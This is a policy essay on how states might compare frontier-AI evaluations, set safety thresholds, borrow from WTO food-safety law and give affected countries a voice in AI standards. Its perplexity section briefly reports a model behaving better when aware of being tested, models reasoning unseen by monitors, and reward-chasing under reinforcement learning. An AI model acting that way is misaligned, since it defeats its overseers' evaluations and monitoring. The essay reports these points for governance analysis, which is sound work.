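The Network's three exercises relied mostly on public benchmarks, and none showed that two institutes would agree on secret tests, such as whether a model can help with a chemical weapon. Agreement may be easier to reach on public tasks. The institutes in the pilot acknowledged that the maths benchmark was probably saturated, meaning that strong models already scored close to the maximum. When every institute records a score above 94%, their results can't differ much. Maths problems also have one right answer, while a chemist may have to judge whether a model's advice on a synthesis would work, and two chemists could differ on that more than two institutes differed on school arithmetic.

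Secrecy also makes it harder to explain why institutes' results differ. The pilot's teams found the cause of their discrepancy by exchanging code and complete transcripts. But if a transcript contained a workable attack on a power grid, A's security rules might forbid its institute from showing the transcript to B's institute.

Governments have good reason to keep some tests private, since models can score higher on public tests if they have trained on them. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST's programme tests models on unseen data and scores them all with the same measures. This makes the models easier to compare, but if NIST does all the measuring, nobody learns whether another institute would get the same result. The programme also starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety, not with tests of weapons or hacking.

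A and B could build two sets of tasks in the same format, one harmless and one dangerous. They could compare everything on the harmless set, including transcripts, and then have a few staff with security clearance run and grade a small part of the dangerous set together. Close agreement on the harmless set would be encouraging but would not guarantee agreement on the dangerous one.

For the dangerous set, the institutes could still publish how many tasks the model solved in both runs, in A's only, in B's only and in neither. Those four numbers are enough for a paired comparison without disclosing any of the tasks. State C would have to trust that A and B counted honestly. But if they also published the harmless set, a laboratory in C could run it and check whether it got the same scores.

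## Moving from shared evidence to a safety threshold

In the invented case, the two institutes have now matched their settings, and both governments accept that A's model solves 66–68% of the 300 hacking tasks. They still disagree about whether to restrict it. A restricts models that score 75% or higher, so it allows the release, while B's threshold is 60%, so it keeps the model off its market.

Both decisions affect State C. Because A allows the release, C's 2,000 firms can go on building on the model, but C's hospitals and power companies face any attacks it makes easier. Because B restricts the model, the 300 firms in C that sell products in B that are built on it lose those sales. C's own developer must also keep its models below 60% or leave B's market.

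### What a threshold contains

A threshold of 60% combines claims about what the institutes measured, what risk follows, and how much risk is acceptable, so it is more than the scientific finding it looks like. Governments often argue about all three claims at once.

Suppose officials in A and B both measure risk as the number of extra serious cyberattacks a year in their own country, and both assume that a model scoring 50% or less adds none. A's officials expect 0.2 extra attacks a year for each percentage point above 50, and B's expect 0.3. A will accept up to five extra attacks a year, and B will accept up to three.

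| Statement (invented case) | State A | State B | What could bring them together |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the institutes measured | 66–68% | 66–68% | Joint testing, which has already done so |
| What risk follows from a score of 67% | 3.4 extra attacks a year | 5.1 extra attacks a year | Uplift studies, incident records, surveys of companies' defences |
| What risk is acceptable | 5 extra attacks a year | 3 extra attacks a year | A political decision or a bargain |

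With these figures, the threshold is 50 + 5 ÷ 0.2 = 75 for A and 50 + 3 ÷ 0.3 = 60 for B.

If a joint study then persuaded both governments that the right figure was 0.25 attacks per point, A's threshold would fall to 70 and B's would rise to 62. The gap would shrink from 15 points to 8. More evidence about the danger could not close the rest, because the governments would still disagree about how many extra attacks are acceptable. Both would expect 4.25 extra attacks from a model that scores 67%, for example, but only A would accept that many.

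They may not even get that far. If B's hospitals run older software than A's, the same model is more dangerous in B, so 0.2 and 0.3 could both be correct. A study would then explain the difference in risk without removing it.

Because the score is uncertain, A also has to decide whether to restrict any model that might be above the threshold or only one that almost certainly is. The plausible range around A's 68% runs from 62.7% to 73.3%, which includes A's revised threshold of 70% but neither of the original thresholds. Adding tasks to the test would narrow the range, but A would still have to judge whether it is worse to restrict a safe model or to release a dangerous one.

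### How the food safety agreement treats risk

Governments already deal with the same problem in food under the WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, in force since 1995. The agreement treats the size of a risk and its acceptability as different questions. It covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from dangers such as contaminants, pests and diseases, but not the help an AI model might give a hacker. The WTO's rules on industrial products and services are a separate matter.

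A government must base its measure on a risk assessment, and generally may not keep the measure without sufficient scientific evidence. But it chooses its own "appropriate level of protection", which the agreement also calls the acceptable level of risk. In a 1998 case about salmon, the Appellate Body, which heard appeals in WTO disputes until 2019, confirmed that a government may even choose zero risk.

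Australia still lost that case because it had banned fresh Canadian salmon to keep out fish diseases while admitting herring for bait and live ornamental fish that posed at least as great a risk. The agreement forbids such arbitrary differences if they lead to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. It also forbids measures that restrict trade more than the chosen level of protection requires. Under similar rules for AI, B could keep its 60% threshold, but not if it admitted another country's model that scored 70% on the same test.

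The agreement encourages common standards without requiring them. A measure that conforms to the standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international food standards body, is presumed to comply with the agreement. A government may aim for more protection than Codex provides if a risk assessment supports its measure. It must also accept an exporting country's different measure as equivalent if that country objectively shows that the measure achieves the importing country's level of protection. This duty is stronger than the one in the WTO's agreement on technical barriers, which only requires governments to consider equivalence.

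When the scientific evidence is insufficient, a government may act provisionally on what it has, but it must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. A similar provision would suit frontier AI, where governments often have to act before anyone has finished an uplift study. B could restrict A's model for six months, say what evidence would change its decision, and start collecting it.

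### The beef hormones dispute

The best-known test of these rules began before the agreement existed. In 1980 European consumers boycotted veal after residues of a synthetic hormone were found in baby food. The European Community, the EU's predecessor, later banned growth hormones in cattle, and from January 1989 it refused beef from treated animals. American farmers used the hormones widely and lost much of their European trade.

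Scientists advising Codex had concluded that the residues were safe if farmers used the hormones properly, but the commission declined to adopt standards on that basis in 1991. In July 1995, with essentially the same scientific advice, it adopted standards for five of the six disputed hormones by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. Fewer than half of its members voted. The WTO agreement had given Codex standards legal weight only six months earlier, so this four-vote majority greatly strengthened the American case.

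The United States and Canada brought complaints, and the Appellate Body ruled on them in January 1998. It held that Europe did not have to match the Codex standards and could aim for more protection. It also held that a risk assessment did not have to quantify the risk, and that a government could rely on a minority of respected scientists. Europe lost because its studies dealt with the cancer risk of the hormones in general, not with residues in meat from cattle given them for growth.

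One scientist who advised the WTO panel estimated that about one woman in a million would get breast cancer from eating meat from treated cattle. The Appellate Body gave his estimate little weight because he had not studied the question himself. If Europe had supported the figure with proper research, the agreement would have let it decide that one in a million was too many.

Europe kept the ban, so in 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European trade a year, and Canada against C$11.3 million. The EU commissioned new research, and in 2003 it made its ban on one hormone, oestradiol-17β, permanent and its bans on the other five provisional. A second round of litigation ended in 2008 without a decision on whether the new evidence was good enough. The Appellate Body objected that the panel had consulted two experts who had helped prepare the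 assessments behind the Codex standards. If someone challenged B's threshold, B could raise the same objection to reviewers from A's institute.

The two sides settled in 2009, 20 years after the import ban began. The EU agreed to import more beef from untreated cattle, the United States agreed to reduce its retaliation, and the ban stayed. The duty to assess risk had made the EU investigate the right question and admit that its evidence on five hormones was incomplete, but the dispute ended only with a trade bargain.

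### Whether a science requirement helps democratic debate

In *Democracy, Science, and Free Trade* (2000), the trade law scholar Robert Howse disputed many critics' view that trade judges had overruled voters in the 1998 ruling. He argued that citizens can choose well only if they have accurate information about the risks, and that a government acting on popular alarm alone may not be giving them what they would want on reflection. A duty to produce a risk assessment puts the evidence in public view, where voters can question it. They can still insist on more protection than other countries do.

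In the invented case, a duty like this would require B to publish both its estimate of 5.1 attacks and its limit of three. B's citizens could then question the limit, and C's government could challenge the estimate without appearing to tell B how safe it should be.

Winickoff, Jasanoff and colleagues make the opposing case in *Adjudicating the GM Food Wars* (2005), about a later WTO dispute over genetically modified crops. They argue that risk assessors cannot avoid value choices, because they must decide which harms to study, over what period, and how much uncertainty to tolerate. If judges treat the assessment as neutral science, they give one country's choices authority over another's. In the AI example, counting cyberattacks leaves out harm from large-scale manipulation. Counting attacks on hospitals separately from attacks on online shops might also change how the two models rank.

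A science requirement can also encourage governments to disguise their reasons. Some Europeans disliked hormone-treated beef for reasons that had little to do with cancer, but cancer was the argument that could succeed at the WTO. If B wanted to restrict A's model partly to avoid depending on a foreign supplier, it would be tempted to exaggerate the hacking risk.

Both arguments have merit, and officials can take account of both by asking B to publish a separate page alongside its risk assessment. The page would list the harms B counted, the ones it left out and any aims besides safety, and explain how B treated uncertainty. B would still have to give evidence for its estimate of the risk, but it would not have to present its values as evidence.

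### Two international scientific assessments

Most governments, including State C's, cannot assess frontier AI risks by themselves. Two international bodies now summarise the research for them.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Governments asked for a review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to reduce them. The British government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. About 30 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in the report. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. The report makes no policy recommendations.

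The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and no more than two may have the same nationality. The Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the first 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Each state has one vote in the Assembly, so State C's vote would have counted as much as that of the United States.

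The General Assembly asked the panel to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Each year, the panel is to write a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN meeting. The first summary was due in time for the dialogue's July 2026 meeting in Geneva.

Neither body has the job of setting a safety threshold. They could help A and B most in estimating risk, for example by reviewing how well scores on hacking tests predict real attacks. A yearly report will often be too late to assess a particular model, but it could still cover how to interpret a type of test. For food, scientists advise and the governments in Codex then vote on a standard. AI has scientific advisers but no equivalent body where governments vote, and who should sit in one is a separate question.

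### The dispute over perplexity

Without such a body, developers have begun to propose measures themselves. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the industry should use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would have a loss of 0.69, and a better model would have a lower loss. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a typical probability of 37%. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or 47%.

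Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70 but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss is useful for this because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well. It also remains informative after models master ordinary benchmarks.

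The proposal includes a measurement and an account of the risk, but no decision about what risk is acceptable. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

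Society may not have long to decide. Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in its account of the dispute, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), OpenAI already has an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. If the recent rate continued, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

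#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

One is that loss does not capture what a model learns through reinforcement learning, a weakness Pachocki had also acknowledged. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports most of the figures in the table below, but the two limits are invented.

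| Model | Loss | Capability score | If developers may not go below a loss of 0.89 | If developers may not exceed a score of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Stopped |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped | Allowed |

The limit on loss stops only GPT-4.5, while the limit on capability stops only the more capable o1 and o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to about 140.

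Kaplan also thinks developers could easily manipulate loss. 机器之心 explains that a developer could make its loss look worse by changing how it winds down a training run, without weakening the finished model. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. To get a worse capability score, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors would be more likely to catch a lie.

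The remaining objection is that if a limit held back pretraining, the stage that determines loss, developers might compensate with more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits, its larger models showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan considers this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

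OpenAI worries about the opposite danger. Models with lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. The two companies accept each other's measurements but disagree about what risk follows from them. An outside scientific body could help with that question.

#### Which firms a measure favours

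The choice of measure also has commercial consequences. A limit on loss would restrict a developer that is strong in pretraining more than one that relies on reinforcement learning, while a limit on capability scores would treat them more alike. Anthropic's loss has fallen quickly in 2026, so it has a commercial reason to oppose a limit on loss, although that does not make Kaplan's figures wrong.

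Some firms can also measure their own models more easily than others. Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. thezvi explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the two numbers are directly comparable because Microsoft has OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. State C's developer would probably have neither, so it could not tell how close it was to the limit.

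Two models that predict a text equally well can have different losses per token if they use different tokenizers. Suppose each has a total loss of 200 on a text of 1,000 bytes. If one divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, and a limit of 0.9 would stop only one of them. Both have a loss per byte of 0.2. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested that developers may need to report a per-byte measure for this reason, and that they will also need shared test data.

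The choice of text also matters. OpenAI tests on its own code, and Pachocki acknowledges that code was a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. A limit based on code could allow a model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at programming, while stopping a less dangerous coding model.

Kaplan would prefer to combine a capability index with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. Kaplan's approach is not neutral either. In Anthropic's published scores, Fable 5.2 has 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's in their public one.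 That difference would improve Anthropic's position in a ranking but put it at a disadvantage under a limit.

Existing laws have the same problem. California and New York identify frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A less efficient developer could cross the threshold with a weaker model. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold ten times lower, which would cover more of its own models and more of its competitors'.

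Before A and B choose a measure, they could apply each candidate measure to the same set of existing models, including the one from C's developer, and publish a table showing which models each measure would stop. If a measure stopped C's model but not a more dangerous one from A, C's government could use the table to object before the measure became a rule.

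## Giving affected states a voice in the rules

State C can object to a measure before it becomes a rule only if B shows C the measure in time. Nothing so far obliges B to do that, or to read and answer C's objection. Whether B should have to depends on what gives a rule-maker the right to set rules that affect people elsewhere. Philosophers and lawyers have given several answers, which would imply different duties for an AI standard-setter, whether that is B's own regulator or a body that A and B run together.

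### Four arguments for hearing outsiders

A democracy needs some voters before it can vote on who its voters should be. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, examines the common answer that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. But nobody knows whom a decision affects until someone has made it. If B sets its threshold at 60%, 300 firms in C lose sales, but at 75% they lose none. Goodin concludes that the vote should go to everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which on many subjects means nearly everyone in the world. A state unwilling to extend the vote that far could instead limit what it does to outsiders or compensate them.

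Some philosophers would give a say only to people who have to obey the rule. C's developer would then qualify, because it must comply to sell in B, but a hospital in C that suffers a cyberattack would not. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties in even the best version of this view and suggest treating it as one part of the wider principle about affected interests.

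The lawyer Eyal Benvenisti asks less of states. His *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013) compares a modern state to the owner of a small apartment in a building that houses 200 families. Its government may put its own citizens first, but it still has minimal duties to foreigners. His summary of the argument, *AJIL Symposium* (2013), lists these as taking foreigners' interests into account, giving them a voice in decisions that affect them, and accommodating them where the state loses nothing by it. A state might even have to accept some loss to prevent a catastrophe. These duties apply whether or not other states do the same. B would have to let C's developer submit the same test results in a different format if this didn't make B's checks any worse.

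Few courts have endorsed this theory directly. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, argues that the International Court of Justice supported it in several respects in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which used the phrase "trustees of humanity". The court was discussing what the present generation owes to later ones, not a duty to consult foreigners about an AI rule.

In *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance*, Stewart (2014) argues that global regulators are often very accountable to the powerful states and industries that set them up, although many critics call them unaccountable. The regulators' decisions hurt the people they disregard. Regulators can disregard a group by failing to collect information about it, let it submit evidence or address its concerns when they explain a decision. They can also do so by harming the group without justification.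 Stewart leaves aside the disregard of weaker states because he thinks it needs different remedies, so his argument supports C's patients and small firms more directly than C's government.

For global institutions, Buchanan and Keohane propose a set of tests. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, reject the view that the consent of states is enough, partly because many governments do not represent their people and partly because a weak state often cannot afford to stay out. They would ask whether an institution:

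- has the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights
- avoids persistent violations of the least disputed human rights
- brings benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed
- follows its own procedures and pursues its stated goals
- gives outsiders the information and reasons they need to challenge its decisions, its goals and whom it answers to

An institution can fall short on one of the middle three and still be legitimate, but meeting more of them strengthens its claim. Outsiders can rarely check those three directly, so Buchanan and Keohane treat openness as a substitute. A standard-setter that will not release its evidence gives outsiders reason to be suspicious, just as a seller who won't let a mechanic inspect a used car gives the buyer reason to suspect the car.

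| Argument | What an AI standard-setter would have to do | What it could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Goodin | Give a vote to everyone whom a possible rule might affect, or else limit or compensate the effects | Very little, since living abroad is no reason to exclude someone |
| Benvenisti | Consider foreigners, hear them, and accommodate them where this is free | Costly changes, except perhaps to prevent a catastrophe |
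| Stewart | Collect evidence on weaker groups, accept their submissions and address them in its reasons | A vote, in most cases |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Pass the five tests, above all by publishing its evidence and reasons | Participation by everyone affected |

### Whether almost everyone is affected

A frontier model with hundreds of millions of users affects so many people that Goodin's principle seems to exclude nobody. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's broad version is the only coherent one, but concludes that this version cannot draw the boundary the principle was meant to draw. It adds that if people's rights come from their interests, and those interests differ in size, it is far from obvious that the rights should be equal.

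Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, use that last point to propose weighting each person's vote by how much the decision affects them. The votes of people who are barely affected would then have almost no weight. But someone must first decide which interests to count. Suppose B's rule would cost A's developer $900 million a year and the 300 firms in C a combined $60 million. If B weighted votes by financial loss, A's developer would have 15 times the voting weight of all 300 firms together, and a patient in C whose hospital might lose power would have almost none.

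A more practical reply is that people can have a say without having a vote. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) describe the principle's appeal as the idea that people should be able to influence collective decisions that affect them. B could invite comments from anyone in the world, reserve places in technical groups for those with a lot to lose, and leave the final decision to its own institutions.

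### Speed and the danger of vetoes

Wide participation takes time, and frontier models change quickly. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates three possible groups of standard-setters on speed of response, perceived legitimacy and expertise.

| Who sets the standard | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
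| Institutes from the ten countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration, and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the others | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The ISO/IEC committee on AI, SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for working out how models reach their outputs |

SC 42 scores low on responsiveness partly because committees usually revise ISO standards only every five years, though they can do so sooner. It scores low on expertise because its members are general standards bodies, but the institutes could advise them. The ratings are judgements made in 2024, before the American institute took on the task of resisting foreign regulation. That task has probably lowered the American institute's legitimacy abroad.

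The suggested division of work is also questionable. It has the group with the least legitimacy set safety thresholds, because like-minded countries have similar attitudes to risk and can agree more easily. That is reasonable if each country applies the threshold only at home. But the paper also expects other countries to copy the group's standards, and a threshold includes a choice about acceptable risk that C's people had no part in. Test methods need fast revision more than thresholds do, so a small group could write and update the methods if it published its drafts and took comments. A wider body could then set any threshold meant to bind other countries.

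B can hear from outsiders without delaying urgent action. If it found that a model was helping people attack hospitals, it could restrict the model at once and invite comments over the next 30 days. Wider groups can also adopt what smaller ones have started. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a proposal from July's UN meeting in Geneva for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect coalitions of willing countries without creating a global regulator. At the same meeting, Costa Rica suggested that coalitions start with shared terms, comparable risk categories and tests in several languages by 2027.

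Deciding by consensus creates a different problem, because it gives every member a veto. If each member had an independent 95% chance of accepting a draft, ten members would all accept it 60% of the time, and 35 members only 17% of the time. If two thirds of the votes were enough, the draft would almost always pass. Stewart finds that consensus works best when the participants share a professional background, can all afford to take part and have little to gain or lose from the result. A group choosing a format for test logs might meet those conditions, but one choosing a threshold would not.

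Buchanan and Keohane reject a veto for every state because it would let tyrannies block valuable institutions. They argue that powerful states generally threaten weak ones more when acting outside institutions than inside them, in reply to the concern that weak states need a veto for protection. C could therefore do worse if universal vetoes made the system collapse than if the system survived and C sometimes lost a vote.

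### Separating firms from people exposed to harm

If B gives C's government a seat, that government's representative might speak only for C's developer. The developer has a clear financial interest and the money to brief officials, while the patients a cyberattack would harm do not yet know they would be its victims. Zaring's *Response to Richard Stewart* (2014) observes that many people affected by global regulation take no part in it because they find the process hard to follow or live in developing countries.

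The largest developers, by contrast, have an advantage. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, points out that a few private companies decide what frontier models to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release them. Benvenisti's 2013 article cites research that found foreign companies influence governments as effectively as domestic ones, and so need no special protection from courts. On this evidence, A's developer needs no extra help reaching B's officials, but it doesn't follow that the same is true of 300 small firms in C that have never hired a lobbyist.

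B can reduce both problems by hearing firms separately from people exposed to harm. A firm whose sales B's rule threatens can fairly ask for notice, equal treatment with its competitors and a rule that costs no more than B's safety aim requires, but not for B's residents to accept more danger so that it can earn more. People who face attacks have a stronger claim, because their health and basic security are at stake. Benvenisti suggests that a state might have to accept burdens for foreigners in a catastrophe, which would apply to C's hospitals but hardly to its developer's profits.

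C's developer may also want B to relax its threshold, while C's hospitals want A to tighten its own. If C's trade ministry wrote one submission for everybody, B might never hear from the hospitals. C could instead send its health ministry's evidence separately, and B could accept comments directly from hospitals, unions and consumer groups.

Regions also differ in their priorities, which a list of firms would not show. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which treats environmental damage, such as electronic waste and data centres' water use, as one of four main kinds of risk. The strategy also includes risks to African values and native knowledge. A test group with no African members might measure hacking well but never consider measuring these harms.

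### Remedies from weak to strong

The remedies below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest. A standard-setter can combine them, and the stronger ones work poorly without the weaker ones, since nobody can comment usefully on a draft they have not seen.

| Remedy | Main costs | A sign that it is working |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Staff time, translation, and removing dangerous details | An outsider finds an error and the standard-setter corrects it |
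| Notice and comment, with a duty to answer | Several weeks' delay and staff to read the comments | Weaker groups' good arguments change drafts as often as powerful groups' do |
| Observer status | Travel and specialists' time; members may bargain elsewhere | Observers' points appear in later drafts |
| A seat on technical groups | Years of expert work, often with outside funding | The group uses the new member's data or text |
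| A vote | Slower agreement and less power for the founders | Members change a draft to win the newcomers' votes |
| A right to review | Legal fees, delay and the reviewers' pay | Reviewers send some decisions back, and officials start avoiding the same mistakes |

#### Publication

Even a right to information can change what an institution does. People harmed by a World Bank project can complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel. Stewart cites a study by Hale which found that in over half of the panel's cases, the release of information alone affected the Bank's behaviour. This is better evidence than a count of published documents because it concerns what the Bank did. The panel's power to investigate may have made the Bank take the information more seriously, so publishing information on a website without a reviewer might achieve less.

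The full files alone may be too much for C's officials to use, so B should also publish a short account of its evidence and reasons, preferably in a language they read. Some negotiations may still need to be private, because representatives bargain more rigidly in front of an audience.

#### Comment with a duty to answer

Under notice and comment, a regulator publishes a draft, accepts written comments for a fixed period and then decides. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, adopted a version of this procedure and released a great deal of information. According to Stewart, large banks sent most of the comments and campaign groups hardly took part, although consumers had an enormous collective interest in the result. He still thinks weaker groups generally do better with such procedures than without them, because the alternative is informal access, which powerful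 firms also have more of.

Requiring B to answer comments makes them harder to ignore. B should reply to each substantial argument rather than each letter, so that a hundred copies of one industry letter count once. In each reply, B should explain what it changed or why it changed nothing.

Influence is harder to measure than participation. Suppose A's developer asks B for 100 changes and gets 40, while firms and hospitals in C ask for 50 and get 5. The gap between 40% and 10% would be a warning, but C's requests might have been weaker, or A's developer might have asked only for what it expected to get. B could remove the senders' names from a sample of requests and ask an outside panel which deserved a change. If the panel approved C's requests much more often than B had, B would have good evidence that it had disregarded C.

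#### Observers and technical groups

Observers can hear objections as they arise and reply before members settle on a text. At Codex, which sets food standards, business associations and campaign groups may attend and speak at meetings where governments decide. Regular observers can become so involved in the discussion that observing is hard to distinguish from deciding. But Stewart reports that some people who have studied Codex find that its standards still favour producers too much.

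A seat on a technical group lets a country influence a standard early, because experts there choose the tasks, data and definitions before governments see a draft. Many countries cannot afford to take part. In 2003 the UN's food and health agencies set up a trust fund to help poorer countries participate in Codex, and until 2015 it spent most of its money on sending delegates to meetings. It also supported a project in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan that measured fungal toxins in sorghum, an important African crop, and gave Codex's scientific advisers data from the region. A second fund replaced the first in 2016 and gives countries grants over several years to build up their food standards work at home. The change suggests that travel money had not been enough, since delegates without data or instructions can contribute little at meetings.

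For AI, the equivalent of the sorghum data might be hacking tasks based on the older software that C's hospitals use, or prompts written by speakers of C's languages. A's and B's institutes would find these hard to produce, so C's experts would contribute something the group needs.

#### Votes and membership

Founders usually resist sharing votes, and equal votes may not bring equal influence. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers, and gives richer and poorer countries equal weight within each. A study by Dingwerth, cited by Stewart, found that the standards still disproportionately favoured richer countries. Some poorer regions had plenty of representatives, but they lacked the money or ability to affect decisions. This study comes closest to measuring influence among the evidence on votes, and it suggests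 that C should not give up much expert funding for a vote.

The drug-standards council ICH began as a club led by its founders and later admitted other regulators. Regulators and drug industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States started it in 1990 to agree on the evidence needed to approve medicines. Before ICH was reformed, Stewart criticised it for broadly allowing placebos in clinical trials despite ethical objections from doctors and some developing countries. In October 2015 ICH became an association under Swiss law and opened its membership to other regulators. The regulators of Brazil and South Korea joined in 2016 and China's joined in 2017. By the end of 2024 ICH had more than 20 members.

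Before becoming a full member, a regulator had to attend meetings, supply experts to working groups and apply three existing guidelines, so newcomers accepted some rules that they had no part in writing. The founders kept permanent places on the management committee, while newer members had to win election, as China's regulator did in 2018. The membership list shows that access widened, but a researcher would have to compare successive drafts of the guidelines to find out whether the newcomers changed them.

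A club can also apply its rules to outsiders without giving them a vote. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. In June 2000 FATF named 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, including the Bahamas, Israel, the Philippines and Russia, and told its members' banks to take special care with business from them. It added eight more in 2001. None of the 23 belonged to FATF when it listed them. They could comment on draft reports about themselves but had no vote on the criteria or the list. FATF had a separate procedure for its own members, under which it threatened in 2000 to suspend Austria for allowing anonymous savings accounts.

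Myanmar, the last country on the list, came off it in October 2006. Most of the others had changed their laws to get off it, so the pressure spread the rules, but it did not give those countries a say in them. Russia did get a say by joining FATF in 2003, the year after it left the list, but a small island territory had no prospect of joining. If A and B published a list of countries with inadequate AI testing, C could end up in the same position as the islands, able to correct mistakes about itself but not to question the standard.

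#### Review

A right to review lets an outsider ask an independent body to check a decision. It matters most when a decision can do serious damage before the other side is heard. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council listed Al-Barakaat, a Somali money transfer network, as a suspected financier of terrorism, and states froze its assets. Stewart explains that people and companies on such lists had no procedural rights and did not know the Council was considering them until it had finished. Tens of thousands of Somalis who depended on money from relatives abroad could not get it. C's 2,000 firms would be in much the same position if A suddenly cut off its developer's model.

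Judges can also protect people who are not parties to a case. In *The Law of Strangers*, Benvenisti and Shlomo Agon (2017) found that concern for outsiders has played a significant part in WTO rulings on trade disputes since the organization began in 1995. C would be unwise to rely on this alone, because it would have to wait for a dispute and could not be sure the judges would consider its interests.

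Regulators often oppose review as slow and expensive, and Stewart accepts that they may be right in fields such as security. A limited review would meet part of this objection. The reviewer could check whether B had considered the evidence, answered the main arguments and treated similar models alike, but could not replace B's view of acceptable risk with its own. B's restriction could stay in force during the review if lifting it might be dangerous.

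### Choosing remedies for State C

C should ask for different things from A, from B and from any body they run together. C has a strong case that B should publish its own safety threshold, give C a right to comment on it and be required to answer those comments. The case for giving C a vote is weak, because B's residents bear much of the risk and legislatures are unlikely to let a foreign government vote on domestic rules. B could give C's hospitals the same right to comment, even though its rule does not bind them. If B blocked C's model while admitting a more dangerous one from A, C's developer should be able to ask for a review.

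A's decisions need different treatment. Before A releases a model, C's health ministry should be able to tell A what a cyberattack would do to C's hospitals, since A's own risk estimate counts only attacks in A. Before A cuts off supply, it should warn C and invite comments. If the danger is too urgent for that, A should explain its decision within days. A should also consider letting existing customers keep access until they have switched, which would take 600 firms in C more than six months. Delaying the cutoff for those firms might do A very little harm if the danger came from a flaw that A's developer could fix or from users outside C. Benvenisti's duty to accommodate foreigners would then apply, but it would not if access by anyone were dangerous.

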